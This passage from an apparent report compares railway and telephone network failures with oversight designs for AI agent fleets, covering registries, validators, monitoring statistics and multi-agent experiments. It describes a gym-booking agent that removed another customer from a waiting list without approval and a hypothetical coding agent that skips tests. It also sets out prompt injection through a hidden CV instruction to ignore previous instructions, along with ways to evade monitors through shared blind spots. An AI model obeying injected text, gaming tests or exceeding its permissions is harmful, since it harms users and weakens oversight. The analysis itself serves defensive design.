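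When the screens froze, the dispatchers could not tell how serious the fault was. The Japan Times (2011) reported that JR East suspected faults in the parts of the network that control schedules and track signals. In its own account, published the next day, JR East described only a missing display and said it had ordered the general stop so that staff could check whether the centre and the stations held the same data.

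The railway designers of 1981 had planned for the opposite, letting trains keep running when the control room lost its link to the stations. But in 2011 the dispatchers had just changed the plans for 24 trains. If only some stations had received the changes, station equipment could have sent off trains the dispatchers wanted to hold. Local control is easier to trust when everyone knows which plan the local controllers are following.

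Stopping everything also stranded eight trains, which the dispatchers had been trying to avoid, and affected 81,200 people, according to *情報システムの障害状況 2011年前半データ* (松田 and 金沢, 2012), a survey of computer failures by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. After the forecast returned, staff needed another 23 minutes to confirm that the stations were under proper control. A quick way to compare each station's timetable with the centre's without relying on the forecast might have saved much of the 75 minutes.

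松田 and 金沢 list the direct cause as a mistake, because dispatchers entered more corrections than the system could handle. They also note that JR East had not shared information about the limit, which makes it hard to blame the dispatchers. JR East told dispatchers to clear outstanding corrections before entering more, and considered changing the program so that it would keep displaying the forecast above 600. The program change is the better remedy, because following the instruction would slow dispatchers down in the kind of emergency in which they need to hold many trains quickly.

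#### Earlier losses of the forecast

COSMOS had lost its forecast before. On 16 November 1997, dispatchers were rearranging trains after a three-hour power cut when an inconsistency in the record of a train leaving its depot interrupted the forecast display. It came back briefly and then failed for the rest of the day. The trains could still run, but without the display the dispatchers fell behind and delays grew. The resulting timetable changes exceeded the capacity of the planning computers, and COSMOS could not switch to the next day's date, so the forecast was missing on 17 November as well. 川崎 counts 229 cancelled and 267 delayed trains over the two days.

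The failure of 29 December 2008 also came the day after snow and strong winds had disrupted the timetable. Staff worked through the night to enter a new one, according to the newspaper Dawn. In the morning, five Shinkansen lines did not run for about the first three hours of service. The Japan Times reported 112 cancelled trains, 146 late ones and about 137,700 people affected. It said the fault was thought to have occurred during a system switch-over between midnight and 6 a.m. That resembles the failed change of date in 1997, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, because JR East was still investigating whether the fault lay in the system or in the data its staff had entered.

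### Telephone switches that crashed one another by recovering

AT&T's long-distance telephone network relied on ideas similar to those behind ADS, though it was not an ADS in Hitachi's sense because its switches sent messages to particular neighbours. Each of its 114 large switches could detect its own faults, withdraw from service, repair itself and return, and the switches kept track of which neighbours were working. On 15 January 1990, these abilities caused much of the network to fail.

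Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduced the company's official report, which explains the chain of events:

1. At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York detected a minor hardware problem. It asked the connected switches to send it no new calls and spent four to six seconds on a routine recovery.
2. The New York switch then resumed work and sent out new call attempts. The first one to reach a neighbouring switch told it that New York was working again, and a processor there began to update its record.
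3. For several seconds, a software flaw left this processor vulnerable. Two more call attempts from New York, less than a hundredth of a second apart, damaged some of its data, and the switch took the processor out of service.
4. A duplicate processor took over the traffic. Another closely spaced pair of call attempts disabled it too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network that coordinated calls.
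5. The neighbouring switch recovered, resumed sending call attempts, and so exposed its own neighbours to the same flaw.

Every switch contained the flaw because AT&T had installed the same update in all of them in mid-December. Under the previous software, a switch signalled that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. The update made this faster by treating the first new call as the signal. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays an explanation by AT&T's Larry Seese that an affected switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. The switch then spread the problem when it returned to service.

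The programming error was small. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper by Burke (1995), reconstructs it as a misplaced "break", an instruction in the C language that makes a program leave a block of code. If a second message arrived while the program was still handling the first, the program left a larger block than the programmers intended, so it skipped the step that prepared the memory for the new message and overwrote important data.

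Staff at the network's control centre saw the failure spread within seconds, but their standard procedures did not stop it. The staff had never seen this kind of fault and had to infer the cause from the messages passing between switches. Eventually they suspended signalling traffic on the backup links. With fewer messages arriving, the switches had time to finish their updates, and the network stabilised at 11:30 p.m. The next day AT&T went back to the previous program. By Burke's account, almost half of all calls failed over nine hours, more than 50 million in total.

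AT&T's operators at first refused to give callers the numbers they needed to reach competing networks, which made the effects of the breakdown worse. The company's chairman admitted the refusals in the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). Operators were later told to offer the numbers. The competitors used other equipment, and their networks were the backup that still worked that afternoon.

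#### Testing the update

AT&T maintained that it had tested the update rigorously in its laboratories and could not have predicted the combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a software-testing tool, argues that tests covering every branch of the program would have revealed the error. This is plausible because the faulty instruction was in a branch that ran only when two messages overlapped, but a test would also have had to check the data afterwards.

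A short trial in the live network would probably have missed the flaw. The update ran in all 114 switches for about a month, including the busy Christmas season, before it caused a collapse on a day with less traffic than a normal Monday. Leaving the old program in half of the switches would have offered better protection, because those switches would not have had the flaw and should have survived the closely spaced calls. An operator who wants this protection has to pay to maintain two versions for longer than rare faults take to appear.

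Separate ownership does not guarantee such variety. In 1991 telephone customers in California and Pennsylvania lost service in a series of outages. Their local networks all used the same kind of signalling equipment, made by DSC Communications. Time reported that the company traced the outages to flaws in its software.

#### Returning to normal

The Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo had a related problem in June 2011. Hardware failed in the system that kept track of its customers' phones, and backup equipment took over. The switch-over caused a surge of phones registering their locations, which overloaded the software, and Docomo restricted traffic until the system was stable. But when it returned to normal operation, a bug in the switching software triggered another switch-over and the congestion came back. 松田 and 金沢 put the number of affected phones at about 1.72 million.

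In both networks, the return to service caused a burst of activity that the other parts had to handle. Engineers can reduce this danger by bringing parts back one at a time and limiting how fast each resumes work. AT&T's switches would have been safe if the call attempts had arrived further apart.

Disconnecting part of the system was often the remedy. AT&T's engineers suspended the backup links, and station staff in Tokyo disconnected the ticket gates from their server. In May 2006, a faulty train control device on Tokyo's Keihin-Tohoku Line set off an abnormal signal that kept circulating between devices, and trains could not run. After about three hours, engineers cut one of two duplicate connections and the system recovered, as 川崎 reports. A duplicate connection normally protects a system against a broken link, but it also gives a bad signal another path.

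Local autonomy was valuable at this point. The people in charge can disconnect a ticket gate from its server only because the gate can work without it. They also need to know which connections they can safely cut, and to have a way of cutting them that does not depend on the faulty parts.

### The faults that nobody reported

Case reports cannot show how often isolation worked. If a station computer breaks down and the neighbouring stations carry on, passengers may not notice and newspapers may not report it. *情報システムの障害状況 2018年後半データ* (松田 and 目黒, 2019) lists 31 computer failures in Japan in the second half of 2018, four of them in systems that control train traffic, but it includes only failures that the press reported.

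Suppose a railway has five large failures in ten years. Isolation failed in one case out of ten if its equipment broke down 50 times, but in only one out of 10,000 if it broke down 50,000 times. The design would be poor in the first case and excellent in the second, yet the five case reports would read the same. Burke considered the AT&T collapse remarkable partly because it was so rare, and believed that the same network had prevented many other problems.

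Case reports also may not reliably show why systems fail. 松田 and 金沢 recorded the direct trigger of each failure but not the deeper reasons. The most detailed accounts come from JR East and AT&T, which had reasons to present their failures as unforeseeable or already solved. Their descriptions of how the failures happened are more trustworthy than their assurances, especially for the 1990 collapse, which AT&T's engineers reproduced in a laboratory.

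Maintenance records would be a better source for the missing number because they also include faults that disturbed nobody. Hauge and colleagues used such records for oil and gas installations. For every broken part, a railway could record how many other parts stopped working as a result.

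## Designs proposed for overseeing many AI agents

Researchers and government agencies have proposed three main ways to oversee many AI agents. Central oversight requires every agent to register with one authority, which logs the agents' actions and can stop them. Distributed oversight has the agents check one another. Layered oversight lets agents decide freely, but a separate, simpler checker reviews each action before it takes effect. A company can combine these designs, and the official guidance of 2026 includes elements of all three.

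### One registry, one log and one stop switch

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses the term "agent sprawl" for departments creating agents until nobody has a complete list. Nobody can supervise an agent they do not know about, so IMDA wants a central system to issue every agent's identity and track its permissions. Each identity should also lead back to a person, department or supervising agent that answers for it.

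The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance CISA and its partners released on 1 May, describes the design in more detail. Every agent has its own cryptographic key and an entry in a trusted registry. Operators regularly compare the registry with the agents running, and other systems refuse any agent or key missing from it. A "policy decision point", a central service that applies the organisation's rules, rechecks identity and permission at every request.

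Suppose an invoice agent in the fleet of 1,000 tries to pay a supplier €900. The payment system sends the request to the central service, which finds the agent in the registry, confirms that it may pay up to €1,000, approves the payment and logs it. To stop the agent, an operator removes it from the registry, and its next request fails. At 200,000 actions a day, the service would handle just over two requests a second, so computing power is not an obstacle.

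The agencies use a hypothetical case to show why one check at start-up is not enough. A customer support system approves a scheduling tool once and keeps relying on that approval. An attacker who takes over the tool can then reach customer accounts and, from there, the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also want one log for all exchanges between agents. If planning, retrieval and payment agents each contribute to a wrong payment and keep separate logs, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused it.

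An outage of the central service would stop much of the fleet if companies follow IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when the approval system fails. The central computers that Hitachi wanted to replace had the same weakness.

A registry also identifies only who is making a request, not whether the request makes sense. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because every log entry carries a trusted identity, the log looks normal and would not raise an alarm, though it would help investigators reconstruct the fraud afterwards.

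### Agents that check their neighbours

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that central oversight, fixed rules and periodic audits "lose traction" once agents mostly respond to other agents. These methods need behaviour that is stable, visible and traceable to someone. In a network, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so small errors can grow as they pass between agents. Agents that each follow their rules can still produce a bad result together, and the people nominally in charge learn of it late and see only part of it.

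Their alternative, which they call Institutional AI, builds oversight into the network through three mechanisms:

- Agents look for drifting behaviour or unusual coordination and propose changes to the common rules.
- Agents assess whether their peers follow the rules, and those with poor assessments lose influence.
- Different agents write the rules, interpret them and carry out the tasks, so that no agent controls everything.

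In the example fleet, a coding agent might start to skip tests to finish faster. Agents that use its code find more errors and give the agent lower ratings, and the agents that merge code then give its approval less weight. A rule-writing agent proposes a ban on merging untested code, and other agents settle disputed cases.

The best argument for this approach is that errors can spread through a fleet faster than outside oversight can catch them. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half the agents. If an error starts with one agent and the number affected doubles every ten minutes, it reaches half of a 1,000-agent fleet in about 90 minutes, long before a daily audit. They present their design as extending human supervision, not replacing it, in cases where outside oversight is too slow.

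ADS subsystems also detect each other's faults without a central controller, but they use fixed rules written by engineers, whereas the agents in Institutional AI can revise their rules. If most coding agents came to regard skipping tests as normal, they could give poor ratings to the agents that still test and adopt a rule that permits skipping. To prevent this, people would have to make some rules that the agents cannot change, which would restore an authority above the network.

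Bisconti and colleagues also acknowledge that supervising models resemble the agents they supervise, so they can inherit the same biases or come to agree with one another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such failures that can happen even when one organisation controls every agent and none is malicious. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Bisconti and colleagues recommend varied oversight signals, several ways of observing the agents and separate authority for different supervisors. They offer Institutional AI as a concept and leave prototypes and experiments to later work, so it is not yet known whether it would correct errors faster than it spread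 them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners adopt the more modest parts of this idea. They recommend redundant agents that check each other's outputs, and trust scores that fall after unusual behaviour. Moderate-stakes actions should require agreement among several agents, and high-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agents, decide which actions need that approval.

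### A separate checker with fixed limits

The clearest description of layered oversight comes from process plants. When a fault falls outside a plant's programmed responses, operators read the alarms, procedures and diagrams and decide how to reach a safe state without a shutdown. An LLM can combine the same information, but it may name components that do not exist or ignore the limits of the equipment. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, therefore let it propose actions but not carry them out:

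1. The system puts the plant's state, the detected fault and the relevant plant knowledge into a prompt.
2. The LLM proposes an action from a permitted set.
3. A validator outside the LLM accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. If the validator accepts, the plant's conventional control system applies the action. If it rejects, the reason goes into the next prompt and the LLM tries again.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineered safety routine takes over.

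Vyas and colleagues write the validator's verdict as

z = V(x, a, K, M)

where x is the state of the plant, a the proposed action, K the stored plant knowledge and M a model of how the plant behaves. The LLM's reasoning is not among the inputs, so a persuasive but wrong argument has no effect on the verdict.

The validator can work in two ways. A symbolic check tests the proposal against the plant's structure, for example by checking whether the named valve exists and whether the plant may move from its present state to the proposed one. This takes almost no time. A simulation applies the action to a digital copy of the plant and calculates the result, which takes much longer. Suppose a reactor is too hot and the LLM proposes a lower temperature target. The target is within the permitted range, so the symbolic check accepts it. The simulation shows that the cooling system is already at its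 maximum and cannot reach the target. The validator reports which limit the proposal broke and by how much, and the LLM proposes reducing throughput instead.

The plant's safety then depends much less on whether the LLM is right. The railways' separate signalling layer works on the same principle, since it can prevent collisions without using the timetable. But safety now relies more on the validator, which catches only the violations that engineers have encoded or that the simulation can reproduce. Vyas and colleagues expect collecting this plant knowledge to be the largest cost. They provide two simulated plants for testing but no performance figures, so the tutorial is evidence that the design is coherent but not that it works well.

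Some office work has limits that are just as exact. IMDA's case studies include Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details never leave that hardware, so the agent cannot leak them. Nobody could write a similar credential for a reply to an angry customer, because the harm depends on what the words mean.

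A company therefore has to sort its tasks before deciding which ones a checker can protect. Dayos, another of IMDA's cases, scored every type of IT request by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

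### Official advice in 2026

The May guidance does not treat these safeguards as sufficient for dangerous work. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to extend their access in stages and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on live monitoring, alerts, logs and ways to interrupt or halt agents.

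In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a small incident that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant made changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A central log would have recorded whose agent did it. A checker that let each agent change only its own user's bookings would have prevented the removal.

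US standards for agents are at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the standards institute NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses. NIST is also preparing security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both as proposed in October 2026. The page's title dates from that month, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

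### Railway mechanisms and their counterparts

Several of these recommendations resemble parts of an ADS, but each of those parts depends on an assumption that is usually easier to meet on a railway than in an office.

| ADS element | Counterpart in an agent fleet | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content code | Typed message, with named fields in fixed formats | The fields hold everything the receiver needs, so it does not have to read free text |
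| Test mode | Shadow running, in which a new agent gets live inputs but its actions have no effect | The inputs would have been much the same if the new agent had really acted |
| Default value | Safe fallback, such as stopping, asking a person or following a fixed rule | A harmless substitute exists, and somebody has identified it |
| External tester | Independent monitor that the agents cannot alter | The monitor does not make the same mistakes as the agents |
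| Gateway | Permission boundary between groups of agents | Everything that passes between the groups goes through it |

IMDA recommends typed function calls between agents instead of free text. An invoice message with fields for the supplier number, amount and due date is hard to misunderstand. But a function call normally goes to one receiver, so adding a monitor can mean changing the senders. Content codes avoid this problem, but a fleet that uses function calls avoids it only if its messages also go to a common log, like the one the agencies recommend.

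Shadow running is less informative for an agent that holds conversations than for a program that reads sensors. Suppose a supplier disputes an invoice. The old agent offers to pay half, while the new one, running in shadow, would have asked for the delivery note. The supplier sees only the old agent's offer and replies to that, so from then on the new agent is responding to a conversation it would not have had. The company can see the new agent's first reply but not how the dispute would have ended if that reply had been sent.

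Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded faults at every model update and judging the results by the validator's verdicts rather than by how closely the new wording matches the old. They also advise logging the exact model version with every decision, because a provider may change a cloud model without notice.

As a fallback, the agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. This leaves some work half finished and can create a surge of requests. If a supplier introduces an unfamiliar invoice format, all the invoice agents may refer cases to staff on the same morning.

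For independent monitoring, the agencies recommend using several systems to compare the agents' own reports with logs that the agents cannot edit. They also recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. In the example fleet, a boundary could keep office agents out of the code and coding agents out of the payment system. But the office agents still send repair requests to the coding agents, so the text of a customer's complaint crosses the boundary even though the customer cannot access anything behind it.

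### Messages that act as instructions

The largest difference between an ADS and an agent fleet is that a bad message can turn a healthy agent into a faulty one. In a railway ADS, messages are data, so a wrong timetable makes a station computer request the wrong routes but does not change the computer's program. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, so a message can also act as an instruction and change what the agent does.

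Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an LLM that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that LLMs may never have an equally complete remedy, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text before it. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions. Both measures make attacks harder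 but don't rule them out. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword them.

Ordinary software does not perfectly separate data from behaviour either. In 1990, messages crashed AT&T's switches, but only because of a programming error that AT&T could remove. An LLM's behaviour depends on the text it receives because its developers designed it that way.

The checks that protect an ADS against bad messages do not stop a hostile instruction, which can arrive on time and undamaged, with a valid signature from a genuine agent. Broadcasting would make the problem worse, because every agent that listens for the subject would read the instruction. Bisconti and colleagues use the term "prompt infection" for an instruction that one agent takes in and passes to the next.

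Typed messages protect against injected instructions where the fields are narrow, since a field for an amount cannot hold a sentence. However, a customer's complaint has to include free text, and an LLM-based monitor that reads it is exposed to the same injected instructions as the agent it watches. The plant validator avoids this because it examines only the proposed action and the plant, although manipulated plant documents could still influence what the LLM proposes.

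David C recommends treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real powers whom an outsider can always trick. The designer should therefore limit what it can do, using safeguards that do not depend on an LLM. One simple rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an LLM should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an office agent reading a customer's complaint could open a repair request, as the customer could, but not grant a refund.

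The rule starts to block legitimate work once agents pass tasks to each other. The repair request quotes the complaint, so the coding agent that reads it should also drop to the customer's privileges, and then it cannot merge the repair. The company could have a person approve the change, or it could forward only typed fields, such as the product, version and error number, and lose whatever else the customer wrote. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data moves through the system, a method called taint tracing. In a fleet that handles outside mail all day, tracing may show that few agents work only with trusted text.

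### The arithmetic of monitoring

Some harmful actions will get past the limits, so the company also needs to detect them. Suppose 10 of the fleet's 200,000 daily actions are harmful. A local monitor beside each agent detects 90% of harmful actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Together, the monitors catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also raise about 1,000 false alarms (0.005 × 199,990). Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 20,000 to one. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating all of them takes 168 hours, a full working day for 21 people.

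A second check can examine only the flagged actions. If it also has 90% recall and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless actions it sees, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 20 false alarms (0.02 × 1,000) and 8 true alarms (0.9 × 9) remain. One person can investigate these 28 in less than five hours. But the company misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one.

The figure of 20 assumes that the two checks make errors independently. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alarms concern payments to new suppliers, which both checks wrongly flag as fraud. The second check then flags all 200, along with 2% of the other 800, so about 216 false alarms reach the staff. Even without a shared error like this, the 2% may be too low if the company measured it on ordinary actions, because the second check receives only actions odd enough to set off the first.

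Harmful actions that both checks miss matter more when the second check is meant as a safety net, examining all 200,000 actions, and an alarm from either check is enough. If the checks were independent, both would miss only 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1). If half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 5.3%. If all the misses are shared, both miss 10%, which is no better than the first check alone.

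| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 8.1 | 20 |
| Both must agree, 200 shared false alarms | 8.1 | 216 |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 9.9 | 4,980 |
| Either is enough, half of misses shared | 9.5 | 4,980 |
| Either is enough, all misses shared | 9 | 4,980 |

These are averages, and a blind spot shared by both checks can make a particular day much worse. An attacker who finds wording that passes both checks can use it for all ten harmful actions, and the company catches none. The same can happen without an attacker if the agents all take the same harmful shortcut and both checks run on an LLM that does not flag it.

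Reducing the number of actions that need checking avoids the question of independence. Suppose permission limits ensure that only 10,000 of the 200,000 actions could do serious harm, and the 10 harmful ones are among them. If the first monitor checks only these and its error rates stay the same, it still catches 9 but raises only 50 false alarms. Similarly, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, can by default read files freely but needs human approval to change them, run commands or make network requests.

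People still have to judge the remaining alarms, and IMDA warns that reviewers may tire of the alarms or come to trust the agents too much. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action, since a low rate may mean they approve everything. But with the first monitor alone, even a perfect reviewer would reject fewer than 1% of the flagged actions, so the rate could not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. The company could instead slip known harmful actions into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

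## Experiments on how errors spread through teams of AI agents

In experiments with small teams of AI agents, the agents sometimes correct each other's mistakes and sometimes adopt them. Passing an answer from agent to agent removes some unsupported claims, but an error in the instructions of one well-placed agent can reach the whole team within a few messages. A coordinating agent filters out many of the other agents' errors but spreads its own. A team that follows the ADS rule that no part may direct another therefore loses this filter but avoids spreading a coordinator's errors.

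### Failures without a planted fault

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (step-by-step records) of agent teams at work. The teams were built with seven software frameworks and ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Human experts developed a list of 14 failure types and agreed closely when they labelled the same traces (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). An LLM then labelled the larger collection.

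| Group | Share of failures | Most frequent types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%), not recognising when to stop (12%), departing from the task's specification (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%) |
| Verification | About 24% | Checking incorrectly (9%), checking incompletely or not at all (8%) |

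Some sources quote different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier set of about 200 traces.

Many of these failures are bookkeeping problems that ADS engineers solved with simple mechanisms. Serial numbers let an ADS computer discard repeated messages, but an agent has no such number to check before repeating a finished step unless engineers record completed steps outside the model. The shares count all failures equally regardless of their consequences, so a repeated search counts as much as a wrong payment.

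The list also reflects the design of those teams, whose agents shared a workspace and a conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each keep a private state, as agents from different departments or companies would. Three of the 14 types, including repeated steps, do not arise among such agents. Those three make up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Other failures occur instead. An agent may have the skill a task needs, but the others may never discover it, or may discover it only if its description happens to use the right words. Content codes avoid this problem in an ADS because engineers agree on them in advance.

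Some teams fail before they start the task itself. *MASLab* (2025) analysed a framework in which an LLM has to list, in a fixed format, the agents it wants to recruit. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes caused 57% of failures on a mathematics test and 53% on a general knowledge test, but only 22% on a harder science test. The case was an outlier chosen for closer study, so these shares are not typical. But they show that typed messages protect the receiver from misreading only if the sender can fill in the fields correctly.

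### One faulty agent in three kinds of team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well teams tolerate a faulty agent. The researchers made one agent in each team unreliable without the other agents' knowledge, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages directly. Six teams of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, wrote programs, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

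The experiments compared three team structures. In a linear team, work passes one way, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat team, all agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, a higher agent such as a judge decides between the contributions of the others. The faulty agent lowered the average score by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of creating faults, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. But the three structures ranked in the same order of loss for both models and both kinds of fault.

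The hierarchical teams benefited partly from redundancy, which an ADS can also provide, so their results are weaker evidence against the ADS rule of equality than they appear. Several of their agents worked on the same subtask, so the judge could compare a bad answer with a good one. The linear teams had only one coder, so agents downstream had no second program to compare. Only two teams represented each structure, and the teams also differed in size, roles and tools.

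The judge was never faulty in this comparison. In a separate programming test, Huang and colleagues planted the fault in agents that hand out tasks, whose instructions the other agents have little reason to question if they merely follow them. The flat team's score fell to 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty, compared with 29.3 when the agent carrying them out was. In one of the linear teams, the score fell to 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

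The type of work mattered as much as the structure. Programming scores fell by 22.6%, but translation scores fell by only 4.7%. This is because a single wrong line can break a program, while a slightly wrong word leaves most of a translation intact. Agents also trusted what others wrote about the code more than the code itself. In one example, they found a bug but accepted the same faulty line once a comment marked it as fixed.

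A more capable model made the faulty agent more harmful. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's role, the average loss rose from 11.4% with GPT-3.5 to 18.2% with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o followed its faulty role more consistently. Better models can also help healthy agents notice mistakes, so teams will not necessarily become more fragile over time. But anyone planning for a compromised agent should assume that it will be as competent as the others.

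Sometimes a planted error improved the result. When the error was obvious, it prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the revision also removed an older mistake that nobody had noticed. More criticism between agents also improved results. In one linear team, a faulty coder cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The score recovered to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector to correct messages.

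### Teams with and without a coordinator

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested how well teams work when nobody plants a fault. It ran 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to repairing software. Every team got the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with.

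In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In decentralized teams, all the agents debated one another. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion among the agents.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Failed tasks relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
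|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column contains the best-known result, an error amplification of 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong results. The fourth column, calculated from the average success rates, shows that independent teams failed only 18% more often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this task-level measure. They also found that error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success after accounting for a team's other features (p = 0.66).

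Independent teams did badly partly because nobody compared their answers. The program that combined the answers did not take a vote, so this result is not evidence against redundancy with voting, which an ADS uses.

Decentralized teams and centralized teams, which have an orchestrator, performed almost equally well on average. However, the orchestrator helped prevent some mistakes. Agents overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases in centralized teams, compared with 11.2% in decentralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones.

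The kind of task mattered far more than the team's structure. On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 81% higher than a single agent and decentralized teams 75% higher. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at the company's operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were immediately visible, and used much of its budget on reporting.

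Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This was the study's most robust result, and it suggests that better models will make teamwork unnecessary for many tasks on which teams helped in 2025. Companies will still run many agents because they have many separate jobs, but they will have less reason to put several agents on the same job.

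None of the tested structures was quite an ADS. The decentralized agents all debated the same problem, while ADS subsystems have separate jobs and use each other's results. The financial teams divided the work in a similar way, but the centralized ones depended on an orchestrator to combine it. The rule of equality guards against the loss of a coordinator, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues switched off the coordinator mid-task to see whether the other agents could continue.

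A team's structure also affects the errors it makes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. When agents criticised each other's estimates, the group talked a correct minority out of its view. In a chain, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier agents had supplied any real evidence. Agents that were supposed to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint. Each error was described in only one case, but all three are plausible risks for a company that adds discussion hoping to improve reliability.

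#### Larger teams

Most teams in these experiments had fewer than ten members. Kim and colleagues tested two models with one to nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while centralized teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) per agent in teams of about eight, though teams of that size may not produce the best applications.

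Communication explains much of this limit. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the average number of turns a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts that ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with the 7 that a single agent needed. It is based on data from teams of up to four, so the prediction for ten is an extrapolation. Still, a company with 1,000 agents could hardly run them as one discussion. It would have to divide them into small teams, and these experiments did not test how errors spread between teams.

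### How far one error travels

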